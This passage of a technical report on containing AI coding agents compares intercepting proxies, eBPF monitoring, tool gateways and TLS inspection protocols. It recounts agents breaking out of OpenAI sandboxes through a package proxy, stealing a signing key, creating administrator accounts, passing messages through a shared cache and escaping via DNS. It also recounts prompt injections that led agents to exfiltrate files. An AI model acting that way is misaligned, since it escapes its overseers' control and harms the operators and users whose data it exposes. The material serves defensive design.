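The package proxy cached software, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it impersonated websites to inspect TLS traffic or had an interception key. The key that the agents took signed logins to the package proxy, so nobody could have used it to forge a website's certificate. Artifactory is also a much larger program than an inspection proxy needs to be, with support for many package formats and for scripts that administrators upload. The incident therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to break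 into a well-made intercepting proxy.

The two are in the same position, though, because each has internet access that the sandbox lacks and has to process messages from the sandbox. Agents that wanted to get out had good reason to study the one program that could already reach the internet.

A stolen interception key would also be much like the stolen signing key. On 19 July the agents didn't need to have left any software running on the package proxy, because they could use the key to make new administrator tokens whenever they wanted. An interception key would similarly stay useful after the operator had removed an intruder and rebuilt the proxy, so the operator would also have to replace the interception root and every injected token.

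An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to attack its proxy. In OpenAI's later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But those tests measured how often the models chose to attack, not whether they could, and they don't show what an agent would do after reading a planted instruction.

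### What OpenAI changed and how others read the incident

OpenAI now aims to ensure that a break-in at one workload or supporting service cannot by itself give an attacker access to the internet or another internal network. According to its technical report, untrusted code from models has to run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. A compromised service should not be able to change its own network restrictions. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

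OpenAI has also extended the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and testing. Responders must now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made that judgement after improving the monitors with what it had learned from the incident.

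Commentators disagreed about how new this was. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered it the first real case of AI escaping human control. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considered it an ordinary failure of isolation, because each agent had its own sandbox but all of them could reach one shared component with network access. A panel summarised in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* found no new attack techniques and blamed familiar weaknesses such as unsegmented networks and accounts with too many rights. One panellist, however, thought so many agents working together was new.

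Horatau's reading is more useful to someone designing a proxy, because it identifies a fault the designer can fix. But an operator can't count on a flaw staying hidden. Willison concludes that the best models, without additional safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists.

After the package proxy, DNS also became a way out. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. Any service that contacts outside systems on an agent's behalf needs the same scrutiny as the proxy.

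### The NSA's advice applied to a sandbox

In 2019, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*, which includes advice on protecting inspection proxies. CISA announced the paper on 19 November, and the NSA's index lists a version dated 16 December. The advice was meant for organisations that inspect traffic on their own networks, so it needs some adjustment for agents.

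The NSA advises organisations to decrypt traffic only once, since a second inspection proxy gives attackers another place to find the plaintext. A sandbox on a corporate network can easily go against this advice, because the company's gateway may decrypt what the sandbox's proxy has encrypted. By then the proxy has replaced the placeholders with real tokens, so the gateway can read them. If the sandbox's proxy inspects traffic well enough, the company could exempt that traffic from decryption at the gateway.

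Inspecting traffic only once is compatible with OpenAI's conclusion that each protection needs an independent backup, because the backup doesn't have to decrypt anything. A separate firewall that lets the proxy reach only approved destinations keeps working after an intruder has taken over the proxy. The firewall can check only addresses and server names, but it has no plaintext or interception key to steal.

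Another recommendation is to limit what the proxy's CA can do. NIAP's *PP-Module for SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy* (2022), a set of US government requirements for these products, warns that an attacker who steals the signing key could use it to sign programs that clients trust, as well as certificates. An operator can mark a CA certificate as valid only for identifying web servers, but the agent's programs have to enforce this limit, as they do with name constraints. The operator should also avoid using the same root for anything else, such as logins to the proxy. This is easier for a sandbox than for a whole company, because a sandbox's operator usually creates the root and configures the programs that trust it.

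The NSA also wants decrypted traffic kept on an isolated part of the network. A sandbox's proxy can do better by inspecting the traffic in its own memory, without sending the plaintext over a network. Logging the plaintext or sending it to an outside reviewer can remove this protection. If a proxy uses a language model to judge requests, as AgentBouncer does, and another company hosts that model, that company receives the decrypted requests.

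Finally, the NSA recommends limiting administrators' access and having someone else audit them, since an administrator could collect passwords from decrypted traffic. A developer working alone can't follow this advice, but a larger operator can, and should also plan for an agent becoming an administrator. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A proxy that reads its settings at startup and offers the sandbox no administrative interface gives an agent less to attack, and any new administrator account should trigger an alert.

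The biggest gap in applying this kind of advice to agents is that the monitored client in an agent's sandbox may be the attacker. In NIAP's requirements, the client is something to protect, and the threats come mainly from outside servers, the network and the proxy's own users.

### Making a break-in less likely and less useful

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of giving an agent access into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A smaller proxy makes a failure less likely. An operator can leave out features the agent doesn't need, such as WebSocket support, caching, plug-ins or a web dashboard, and choose a proxy written in a language that prevents common memory errors. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a test in which even a harmless-looking virtual machine feature, such as a display, added exploitable attack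 surface.

The operator can limit the damage by dividing the proxy's work among processes that cannot read each other's memory. The division below uses three processes, each with only the access it needs.

| Process | Work | What it holds | What an intruder would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Ends the agent's TLS connection and turns each request into a simple record | Plaintext and keys for individual site certificates | The sandbox's traffic, but no real tokens |
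| Signer | Issues certificates for approved hostnames | Interception key | Certificates for any site the root covers |
| Sender | Checks the record against the rules, adds the token and contacts the site | Real tokens and internet access | The tokens and an uncontrolled route out |

An agent that exploits a flaw to take over the parser gains very little. It can submit any record it likes, but it could already send any request, and the sender still applies the operator's rules before adding a token. If one process did all three jobs, the same flaw would give the agent the tokens, the interception key and access to the internet.

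The sender remains the weak point, because some process has to handle both the token and the upstream connection. The sender can avoid most of the risk from hostile replies by decrypting them and leaving the parser to interpret the contents. It should also build each outgoing request from the record instead of forwarding the agent's bytes, since two programs can interpret the same bytes differently. Scanning attachments for malware or customer data requires complex code, so that work belongs in another process without tokens or network access. Cloudflare's sandboxes apply some of this separation by keeping the interception key from the customer's handler.

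Giving every sandbox its own proxy limits the damage further, because an intruder who breaks into one proxy finds only that sandbox's traffic and tokens. Separate proxies also remove a place where agents can leave messages for each other. Green, quoted by Willison, warns that instructions left in the shared package cache changed what other agents did, and that similar messages could spread from agent to agent like a worm. Separate proxies need more memory and can't share downloads, but an operator could supply common packages from a read-only copy. The proxies would still share any flaw in their software, so an agent that learned how to break into one could break into the others.

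The proxy also needs to be cut off from the operator's internal systems. V7's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve to private addresses, but an intruder who controlled such a proxy could switch that check off, so a firewall outside the proxy has to enforce the same restriction. The machine that runs the proxy shouldn't hold cloud credentials. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI got from the package proxy's container to the machine running it, and then to OpenAI's wider research cluster and its cloud secrets.

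If the proxy fails, traffic should stop. Forced routing stops it automatically when the whole proxy crashes, but a single part can fail while the rest keeps forwarding requests. For example, a content scanner might time out, or the log disk might fill up. NIAP requires the proxy to restrict its activity when it can't write audit records. Traffic that the proxy can't interpret should also stop, unless the operator has already exempted the site.

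Blocking traffic when the proxy fails lets an agent interrupt its own work by crashing the proxy, and if the proxy is shared, everyone else's work too. Restarting the proxy automatically after each crash would give an attacker unlimited attempts, so after a few crashes the operator should suspend the sandbox and find the cause. At OpenAI, the outage on 4 July led staff to discover the agents' administrator access.

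### GitHub's trust layers

GitHub's published design for agent workflows shows how some of these ideas work together. It has three layers. The lowest, which GitHub calls the substrate, keeps components apart. It includes the virtual machine, the operating system kernel, the container software and three privileged containers:

- the firewall, which sets up the network and starts the agent's container
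- an API proxy, which forwards requests to the language model and may hold the credentials for them
- a gateway, which starts a separate container for each MCP tool server

The configuration layer decides which components run, how they connect and which tokens each one receives. The plan layer divides the workflow into stages and controls what passes between them. GitHub holds back the agent's changes until the agent has finished by giving write permission only to later stages. Before those stages run, a second AI agent without write access checks the proposed output for leaked secrets and malicious changes, and the workflow stops if it finds any.

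If the agent took over the Squid proxy that filters its web traffic, it would have uncontrolled internet access and could leak any private code it had read. With SSL Bump on, it would also have the session's interception key. GitHub counts the firewall as part of the substrate and warns that the higher layers' guarantees may not hold if the substrate fails. But the credentials for the language model may be in the separate API proxy, and later stages hold the permissions to change the repository. If the damage stayed within the Squid container, the agent still couldn't push a change directly. It would have to put something harmful in its proposed output and get it past the checks.

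The firewall's setup process drops its permission to change routing rules before starting the agent, so an agent that later takes over its own container doesn't inherit that permission. OpenAI's new network controls follow a similar principle.

The gateway in GitHub's design receives tool calls from the agent and also controls Docker on the host, which normally amounts to having administrator rights on that machine. A flaw in the code that reads those calls could therefore expose the whole host. Moving control of Docker into a small separate program that can start only the containers on a fixed list would reduce the risk.

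The other is an optional mode for agents that need more of the host's software. It gives the agent's container read and write access to the host's `/tmp` directory, where SSL Bump keeps the interception key. File permissions may still protect the key, and GitHub may hide the key's directory in this mode, but an operator who uses this mode with SSL Bump should check that the agent can't read the key.

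## Inspecting on the agent's machine or at a tool gateway

An operator doesn't need an interception key if it reads the agent's requests on the agent's own machine, just before the software encrypts them, or at a tool gateway. A tool gateway is a service outside the sandbox that contacts websites on the agent's behalf. Neither approach requires the agent's programs to accept a substitute certificate for GitHub, but with each one the operator has to trust something else instead.

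### Reading requests as they enter the TLS library

Most programs leave encryption to a TLS library such as OpenSSL. When curl requests a repository page from GitHub, it passes the text of the request to the library's write function, which encrypts it. Linux's eBPF feature runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, and an administrator can set one to run whenever a process calls a particular function. An eBPF program attached to the write function can copy the plaintext without changing the TLS connection between curl and GitHub.

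*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such probes to monitor coding agents. It compares the messages between an agent and its language model with the files the agent opens and the programs it starts. In one test, a README file sent the agent to a web page where a hidden instruction led it to upload a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 recorded events into 37, and a second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. Monitoring added an average of 2.9% to the running time across three kinds of coding work.

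*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions that happen long after the agent has finished. Suppose an agent follows a bad instruction and schedules a script that connects to an attacker every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so AgentSight, which follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants, misses it. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. In a test, it traced the script's connection back to the conversation in which the agent had created the script. An intercepting proxy would have recorded a connection from the sandbox, but not where the script came from.

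AgentLoupe made three coding tasks take 4.5% to 8.0% longer than they did with no monitoring. AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% on the same machine, and AgentLoupe with labelling switched off added at most 3.1%. Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks and haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity.

Both systems only observe, so an upload has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. They can also miss programs. According to eunomia-bpf's current *AgentSight* documentation, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Node.js have a TLS library built into their program files, so a probe on the system's shared library captures nothing from them. AgentSight now looks for the built-in copy when it launches a program itself. Its recordings can include prompts, replies and request headers. By default it saves them in the current directory, which may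 well be where a coding agent is working, so the operator should choose another.

### Holding each connection until a verifier approves it

*Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, October 2026) describes a system that uses the same kind of probe to block requests as well as record them. Its connection gate decides whether a program may contact a destination, and its content gate checks what the program then sends. The paper gives detailed measurements only for the connection gate.

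The connection gate works as follows for an agent in a Kubernetes pod:

1. A program in the pod tries to connect to GitHub. Before any packet leaves, an eBPF program in the kernel records the destination and diverts the connection to a relay on the same machine.
2. The relay identifies the process, program file and pod behind the connection. It uses the kernel's and the cluster's records, which the agent can't edit.
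3. The relay holds the first bytes the program sends. For HTTPS these are the ClientHello, which usually contains the server name.
4. The relay describes the connection to a verifier, a service in a separate container with its own signing key. The verifier applies the operator's rules and signs its answer.
5. If the answer is yes, the relay connects to GitHub, forwards the held bytes and copies data in both directions. If the answer is no, or doesn't arrive before a deadline, the relay resets the connection.

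Each approval covers a single connection. It contains the kernel's identifier for that connection and a hash of the destination and the first bytes, and the relay accepts it only once. The agent therefore can't obtain approval for a harmless connection and use it for another. The agent also can't request approval from the verifier, because its connections to the verifier pass through the same gate, which always blocks them.

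This gate passed all 36 checks that Gopalakrishna ran, which included connecting from a child process, renaming the program, forging and replaying approvals, and switching off the verifier. A version that uses ordinary firewall rules instead of eBPF passed the 33 checks that applied to it. The person who built the system also chose the checks, so passing them is good evidence that it works as designed but weaker evidence of how it would withstand attacks they didn't test.

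In a test of 200 connections on one machine, the gate added a median of 4.3 milliseconds to each released connection, and 6.8 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Evaluating the rules took 0.024 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent identifying the process, contacting the verifier and signing. When six pods opened 600 connections on a small cluster, the median rose to 18 milliseconds. Even with that delay, the gate would add less than four seconds to a task that opened 200 connections one after another.

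Gopalakrishna also compared the gate with a proxy and found that a program that opened its own connection got past the proxy but not the gate. However, only an environment variable directed the pod's traffic to that proxy, and forced routing like V7's would also have stopped the program. Beyond what forced routing does, the gate identifies which process opened each connection and uses an approval that nobody can reuse.

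The gate covers only IPv4, so an operator would have to disable IPv6 in the sandbox. It allows DNS lookups through the cluster's own server, and a lookup can carry a little data out. It also stops checking a connection once it has released it. If the operator allows `github.com`, the gate, like a hostname filter, has difficulty distinguishing the company's repository from a stranger's.

### Holding each encrypted record

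The content gate is meant to fill that gap. A probe copies the text each time the agent's program writes to its TLS library. TLS sends the encrypted result in chunks called records, and the relay holds each record until a model has scored the text it contains. The relay has no key to decrypt the records, so it matches them to the text by counting bytes. If the text fails this check, the relay resets the connection and the held record never leaves the machine.

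An early version checked only the first record on each connection. Gopalakrishna showed the weakness with a program that made a harmless request and then, on the same connection, posted a message containing what looked like a card number. The server received both. With the revised version, which checks every write, the server received only the harmless request.

The demonstration used three programs: one with a shared copy of OpenSSL, one with OpenSSL built in, and one with Go's TLS library. All three gave the same result, and each verified the test server's own certificate. Because the gate doesn't alter the handshake, it should also work with services that require a client certificate and with pinned certificates, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists as incompatible with interception.

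This is a long way from a tested product. The demonstration used TLS 1.2 on one machine. In TLS 1.3, later handshake messages look like ordinary data from outside, and Gopalakrishna describes but does not demonstrate a way to handle them. The scoring model is a simple placeholder that looks for features such as sensitive words and card-like numbers. There are no figures for false alarms or for the delay, which would include a call to the model for every write. The probe copies at most 16 KiB of each write. HTTP/2 compresses request headers, so the model would need a decoder to read even the path. The gate examines only what the agent sends, so an instruction planted in a website's reply would reach the agent unchecked.

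If the probe captures no text for a record, the relay blocks that record. A program that uses Rustls, a TLS library for the Rust language, can't make HTTPS connections through the gate until someone writes a probe for it. Programs with their function names stripped out need manual configuration. This will annoy people, but it is safer than AgentSight's way of failing, which is to overlook a program without anyone noticing. When the content gate breaks a program, the operator will soon find out.

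### What the operator trusts instead

For the connection gate, the operator has to trust the kernel, the software that installs the eBPF programs and runs the relay, the verifier, and the services that control the Kubernetes cluster. The operator still has to protect the key that the verifier uses to sign its responses and the key that the relay uses to authenticate its requests. Someone who stole the verifier's key might be able to approve connections that the operator would refuse, but couldn't use it to impersonate a website.

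The content gate also depends on the TLS library, which runs inside the agent's own process. Hostile code in that process can encrypt data some other way or mislead the probe about what it is sending. Gopalakrishna acknowledges this, saying that the connection gate should withstand hostile code, while the content gate is only for an honest agent that has read hostile input. Zheng and colleagues describe their approach as observing at "tamper-proof boundaries", which fairly describes the kernel but not a function in a program the agent controls.

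Hostile input is hard to separate from hostile code when an agent can run programs, because a planted instruction can lead an honest agent to download and run a hostile program. The content gate would probably catch an agent that pastes a customer's record into a request, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to catch a program written to avoid it. An intercepting proxy doesn't have this weakness, since it reads the bytes that reach it, but neither the gate nor the proxy can read data that a program has encrypted before handing it to TLS.

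Probes also suit containers better than virtual machines. A container uses the host's kernel, which the agent can't change unless it escapes. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the probes would normally have to run inside it, where an agent with administrator rights might remove them. Companies found a related problem with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. So the stronger isolation that protects the host can make inspection on the agent's machine harder, while a proxy outside the virtual machine still works.

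Credential injection isn't possible with this design because the relay can delay or block an encrypted record but can't replace a placeholder inside it without breaking the connection. If the agent's program has to log in to GitHub directly, the real token has to be in the sandbox. The probe then copies the token into its recordings, so they need as much protection as the token itself.

### Giving the agent a tool instead of a connection

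With a tool gateway, the agent asks for an action and another program carries it out. Anthropic gives the example of a git tool that forwards the agent's commands to a git proxy on the host. The proxy adds the credentials and contacts the remote repository. Anthropic lists "No TLS interception" among the advantages.

A tool gateway has no interception key because it doesn't impersonate GitHub. The agent calls the gateway directly, and the gateway connects to GitHub as an ordinary client, checking GitHub's certificate against the public roots. The gateway can read the whole request because it writes the request itself, using the arguments the agent supplied.

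Requests to the language model can follow the same pattern, because the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting described earlier sends them unencrypted to a local proxy. In Anthropic's hardened container, a program relays traffic from the local port to a socket shared with the host, so the unencrypted text never crosses a network.

GitHub has a similar proxy for model traffic but warns against relying on it to check which program in the agent's container is calling. A malicious script in the container may also be able to use the model at the operator's expense, even though it can't read the token.

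An incident with Claude Cowork shows why it matters whose credentials a request carries. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload other workspace files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to reach. Anthropic says it fixed this with an intercepting proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's own session token. A gateway that always substitutes the operator's credentials would also have kept the files out of the attacker's account, if the agent had no direct route to the same host.

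Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that runs the program that calls the model outside the sandbox, so model traffic doesn't originate in the sandbox and needs no inspection there. When the model calls an outside tool, a proxy takes a token for that session, fetches the real credentials from a separate vault and makes the call. Moving the program out also cut the median wait for the model's first output by about 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start.

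That service treats git differently. Anthropic says it builds each repository's access token into the sandbox's git configuration so that the agent never has to handle it. But if the token is in git's usual settings file, code in the sandbox can read it.

Claude Code on the web has a clearer separation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a git proxy that gives the sandbox a credential with limited powers. The proxy checks that credential and the git command, for example that it pushes only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token. Anthropic's *claude code on the web* confirms that the user's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine. Because the proxy checks git commands, it can enforce a rule about branches, which a list of permitted URLs can't do.

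The gateway becomes the root of trust for the services it covers. It holds the tokens, checks the servers' certificates and can alter any request or reply, and the agent cannot independently check the gateway's answers. The gateway is also likely to be new code. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up well, while the filtering proxy it had written itself failed in the Cowork incident. A gateway with three narrow tools is at least easier to review than a proxy that must handle every kind of web traffic.

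If an outside company runs the tool, that company can also read the request. Anthropic notes that such a tool can change after the operator has approved it, whereas an operator can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version. Even a legitimate tool can return a web page or README containing planted instructions. The gateway is a convenient place to scan results before the model reads them. Anthropic prefers to scan them live, because after a planted instruction succeeds, the log may contain only an authorised call.

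### When ordinary programs need the network

A coding agent does much of its work by running other people's programs, which aren't written to use the gateway's tools. A package installer needs to reach a registry, and a test suite may call a payment service's trial system. If the agent writes a script that uses an interface nobody anticipated, the script fails until somebody builds a tool for it or opens a route. Anthropic concludes that an operator who wants to modify HTTPS traffic to arbitrary services without writing tools for them still needs an intercepting proxy and its certificate.

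Package installers are easier to handle because most accept a different registry address. The operator can point them to an internal mirror, which has its own name and so doesn't impersonate the public registry. Reflection's network policy for Beam can route package requests this way. The mirror itself needs careful protection, as the break-in at OpenAI's package proxy showed.

Some programs can use a gateway but require HTTPS. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, can send its requests to another address. pkg.go.dev's *proxy* (2026) documents a proxy that filters these requests by the same rules that GitHub's tool gateway applies to tool calls. Because `gh` requires HTTPS for a custom address, the proxy creates a private CA and a certificate for `localhost` when it starts. This setup therefore again needs a small added root, although the proxy identifies itself by its own name, not as GitHub.

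Sennheiser's HeadSetup also needed only a local certificate, but it caused harm by installing a root that could sign for any site. An operator can avoid that mistake by making only `gh` trust the new CA and destroying the CA's private key after it signs the one certificate.

GitHub's agent workflows combine several of these methods. The agent reads issues and code through a tool server, and a hostname filter limits its other web traffic. The operator can choose which tools the server offers. In GitHub's example, the agent can list commits and search code but cannot delete a repository.

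A combination like this has a gap if the hostname filter also permits a service that the gateway covers. Suppose the gateway refuses to push to strangers' repositories, but programs in the sandbox can still reach `github.com` directly. An agent that picked up a stranger's token from a planted instruction could then push to the stranger's repository without using the gateway. The operator should close the direct route to any service the gateway covers, unless the agent's work requires it.

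### One repository request in three designs

Suppose the agent needs to read the company's private repository `myorg/some-repo`, and the operator wants to be sure that it reads no others.

With an intercepting proxy, the agent's program sends the request containing a placeholder token. The proxy checks the path and inserts the real token before contacting GitHub.

When traffic is captured at the TLS library, the program sends the request to GitHub itself, using a real token. The relay first gets approval to contact `github.com`. The program then receives GitHub's own certificate and checks it as usual. The probe copies the request as the program writes it, and the relay holds the encrypted version until the scoring model has approved the path.

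With a tool gateway, the agent calls a tool and supplies the repository's name. The gateway confirms that the repository belongs to `myorg`, makes its own request with the token it holds, and returns the result.

The table leaves out administrators of the host, who can usually interfere with any of the three.

| | Intercepting proxy | Capture at the TLS library | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the request on its way to GitHub | The proxy | The relay and the scoring model | The gateway |
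| Who can alter it on the way | The proxy | Nobody; the relay can only delay or block it | The gateway |
| Who can impersonate GitHub to the agent | The proxy, and anyone on the network path who has the interception key | Only someone with a false certificate from a public CA | The gateway, in the answers its tools return |
| Where the real token is | The proxy | The sandbox | The gateway |
| If the agent runs hostile code | The proxy still reads what arrives | The code may mislead the probe | The gateway still reads every call |
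| Which programs can use it | Those that accept the interception root | Those whose TLS library has a probe | Those that can call the tool |

An intruder who took over the gateway could lie to the agent about what the repository contains and use the company's token. For this one service, that is as serious as taking over an intercepting proxy. But the intruder would gain nothing that works against other websites, or against a laptop that trusts the same root. An intruder who took over the relay could read requests and release ones the operator would have blocked, but couldn't change a file sent from GitHub to the agent.

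The gateway seems the best of the three for a service such as GitHub, which the agent uses constantly and for a predictable set of actions. It keeps the token out of the sandbox and applies rules about repositories and branches directly, without an interception key that could be leaked. Capture at the library is more useful for recording an agent's behaviour than for stopping hostile code. Interception is hardest to replace where unmodified programs need to reach a site shared by many owners and the operator needs to control what they send there.

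## Protocols that allow inspection without impersonation

An intercepting proxy impersonates GitHub because TLS has no role for a third party. Since 2015, researchers and standards bodies have designed several ways to inspect traffic without a substitute certificate. The client and server can give the inspector its own keys, the server can give it a secret that decrypts the server's connections, or the client can prove that a message follows the rules without revealing the message. The papers on these designs call the inspector a middlebox, a general term for a device on the network path that does more than forward packets.

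### Keys for a named inspector

Multi-context TLS (mcTLS), a research protocol from 2015, divides a connection into parts such as the request headers, the request body and the response. Each part has separate keys for reading and writing. An inspector with only the read key can decrypt that part, but the client and server will detect any change it makes. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a DNS filter, which needs to read requests but not change them.

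The client and the server each contribute half of the material for every key they share with the inspector, so neither can admit an inspector without the other. For an agent's request to GitHub, the client and server could let the proxy read everything but write only the request headers, where it would insert the real token. An intruder who took over the proxy could read the company's code but couldn't alter it on its way to the agent.

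A dishonest client could try to hide a customer's record in a part of the traffic that the inspector has no key for. The inspector can prevent this by refusing any connection unless it has read keys for everything the client sends. But mcTLS only works if the server supports it, and public websites such as GitHub don't appear to.

In *The Man in the Middlebox*, Peled, Zevenbergen and Feamster (2019) doubted that requiring consent was a sufficient safeguard. They were considering internet providers, whose customers might lose their connection for refusing inspection. Consent is less of a problem for an agent, because the operator who wants the inspection also runs the client. The paper's warning that the inspector becomes a single point of failure applies to agents as much as to people.

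The European standards body ETSI later based its Middlebox Security Protocol on mcTLS. According to *Analysis and Consideration on Management of Encrypted Traffic* (2018), ETSI's version makes insertions and deletions auditable and addresses weaknesses in the original. The paper also describes mbTLS, a related design that can work with existing TLS software. With mbTLS, an endpoint can ask the inspector for evidence of which program the inspector is running. Special hardware produces this evidence, so the operator has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

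Researchers found that with many inspection products, the client can't tell what the proxy accepted from the real server. Middlebox-aware TLS (maTLS), from 2019, addresses this problem with a protocol in which each inspector has a certificate in its own name. The client receives that certificate, the real server's certificate, and a signed record of the TLS version and cipher used on each segment of the path. An agent's program could therefore reject a proxy that had accepted an expired certificate for GitHub.

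The inspector in maTLS can read everything, and the endpoints can check whether it had permission for any change it made. These checks protect an honest client from a careless or dishonest inspector. A dishonest client could skip them but would gain little, since the inspector still decrypts whatever passes through it. maTLS also requires changes to servers, as Grubbs and colleagues point out. A later proposal, *mdTLS* (2023), is meant to make the approach more efficient, but servers would still have to change.

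### A server secret that decrypts recordings

ETSI published Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) in 2018 as part of the same series of standards. It leaves the client unchanged and alters how the server chooses its keys. In the Diffie–Hellman exchange described in the first section, the server picks a new secret *b* for every connection. An ETS server instead uses the same *b* for many connections and shares it with the inspector. The inspector takes the client's key share, *g^a*, from the ClientHello, raises it to the power of *b*, and derives the same session keys as the server. The inspector can work from a copy of the packets, so it doesn't have to be on the path.

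A dishonest client can't withhold anything the inspector needs, because every client has to send *g^a* to complete the handshake. It can hide data only by encrypting it before TLS does, which would work against any design that reads traffic.

ETS drew strong objections because it gives up forward secrecy for as long as the server keeps the same secret, *b*. Anyone who steals *b* can decrypt every recorded connection that used it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this weakness as CVE-2019-9191. Critics also objected that ETS doesn't require the client's agreement. ETSI's standard puts a notice in the server's certificate, but ordinary clients ignore it and treat the connection as normal TLS 1.3. ETSI first called the protocol eTLS but renamed it after the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, complained that people would confuse the two.

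NIST has since published a similar method with shorter-lived secrets. In the final version of the guide mentioned in the first section, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) demonstrate several ways for a company to read TLS 1.3 traffic to its own servers. NIST's *Build Implementation* explains who holds the keys in each:

- **Bounded-lifetime keys.** A central key service creates a new Diffie–Hellman key pair for each period and sends it to the server and to a decryption device. The device can then decrypt every connection the server accepts in that period.
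- **Exported session keys.** Software on the server copies each session key as the server negotiates it, and sends it to the decryption device and the key service.
- **Break and inspect.** A middlebox holds the servers' real certificates and private keys, and makes one TLS connection to the client and another to the server.

The middlebox in the last design doesn't need an interception root, because the company owns the servers and can give it their genuine keys.

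A company can limit what a thief can read by changing the secret often. Writing about an earlier version of the idea, Pomcor called this "a kind of imperfect forward secrecy", since nobody can decrypt the old traffic after the company deletes the key. But a company that wants to analyse recordings later has to keep the key, and the protection begins only when it deletes every copy. NIST notes that these keys are ephemeral under the TLS 1.3 standard but static under NIST's own standard for key exchange.

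Each exported session key exposes only one connection, but this approach requires storing a key for every connection. NIST's design encrypts the stored keys under a master key that a hardware security module manages. With bounded-lifetime keys, the tool that analyses recordings doesn't get the server's secret. It sends details of the handshake to the key service, which returns only the keys for that session. An operator who keeps recordings of an agent's traffic could separate the analysis tool from the key service in the same way, so that an intruder in the tool would have to request each session's keys and leave a record of the requests.

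When NIST circulated a draft in early 2024, John Preuß Mattsson argued on the IETF's TLS mailing list that any need for visibility should be met within the endpoints, with authenticated access to as little data as possible. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is capture at the TLS library, as in Gopalakrishna's content gate. But hostile code may control the agent's endpoint.

An operator could use NIST's methods for an agent's connections to the company's own package mirror or tool gateway, but not for its connections to GitHub. For the company's own services, the methods would work even if the agent was hostile.

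### Proving that a message follows the rules

The main design in Grubbs and colleagues' paper requires no change to the server, and the inspector can't read anything. The client keeps its message and session key secret and gives the inspector a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted message complies with a policy. Such a proof convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing why.

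For an agent that may request only paths beginning with `/myorg/` on GitHub, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software downloads the policy from the inspector, along with the parameters it needs to create proofs.
2. It opens an ordinary TLS connection to GitHub and checks GitHub's real certificate. The inspector keeps a copy of the handshake messages as they pass.
3. It encrypts the request and creates a proof that the path is allowed.
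4. It sends the encrypted request and the proof to the inspector.
5. The inspector checks the proof. If it is valid, the inspector forwards the encrypted request to GitHub, and otherwise drops it.

The proof concerns three things the inspector can see: the handshake messages *T*, the client's key share *A* within them, and the encrypted request *C*. The client proves that it knows a secret *a* for which all of these hold:

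- *A* = *g^a* mod *p*
- *K* = DeriveKey(*a*, *T*)
- *M* = Decrypt(*K*, *C*)
- *D* = Extract(*M*)
- Policy(*D*) = true

*K* is the session key, *M* is the request, and *D* is the part of the request that the policy covers, here the path. The proof doesn't reveal *a*, *K*, *M* or *D*. The inspector learns that the request complies, and otherwise sees only what any observer would, such as the destination address, the size and the timing.

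Creating such a proof is slow because the client has to express every step as a set of equations over a finite field, called a circuit. A circuit has no loops, so the programmer has to write out each loop for its maximum number of iterations. Ordinary ciphers and hash functions, which run quickly on a processor, become hundreds of thousands of equations.

### Why the proof needs the real session key

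A dishonest client might try to create a proof about a permitted request while sending GitHub a forbidden one. Proving that it knows some key that decrypts *C* to a permitted request isn't enough to rule this out, because the ciphers in TLS 1.3 don't guarantee that an encrypted message has only one valid decryption. Cryptographers have shown how to construct an encrypted message that decrypts correctly to different texts under two different keys. A client could use one key for the proof while GitHub used the other and read a push to a stranger's repository.

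Requiring the decrypted text to have the right format isn't a reliable defence either, since researchers have built such double messages even for structured files like images.

The first two lines of the statement force the client to use the same key in the proof that GitHub will use to decrypt the request. The client sent the key share *A* to GitHub in the ClientHello, and only one value of *a* matches it. Together, *a* and the handshake messages determine *K*.

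Proving those two lines directly takes a lot of computation, because the circuit has to repeat the key exchange and process the server's whole certificate chain. Grubbs and colleagues avoid this work by using the keyed checksum that the server sends at the end of its part of the handshake. This checksum depends on the shared secret and all the earlier messages. The client can therefore give the circuit the intermediate values as private inputs and prove that they reproduce the checksum, without recalculating everything that led to them.

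On a long connection, the client gives the inspector a hash of the session key and proves once that the hash comes from the right key. Each later proof only has to show that its key has the same hash.

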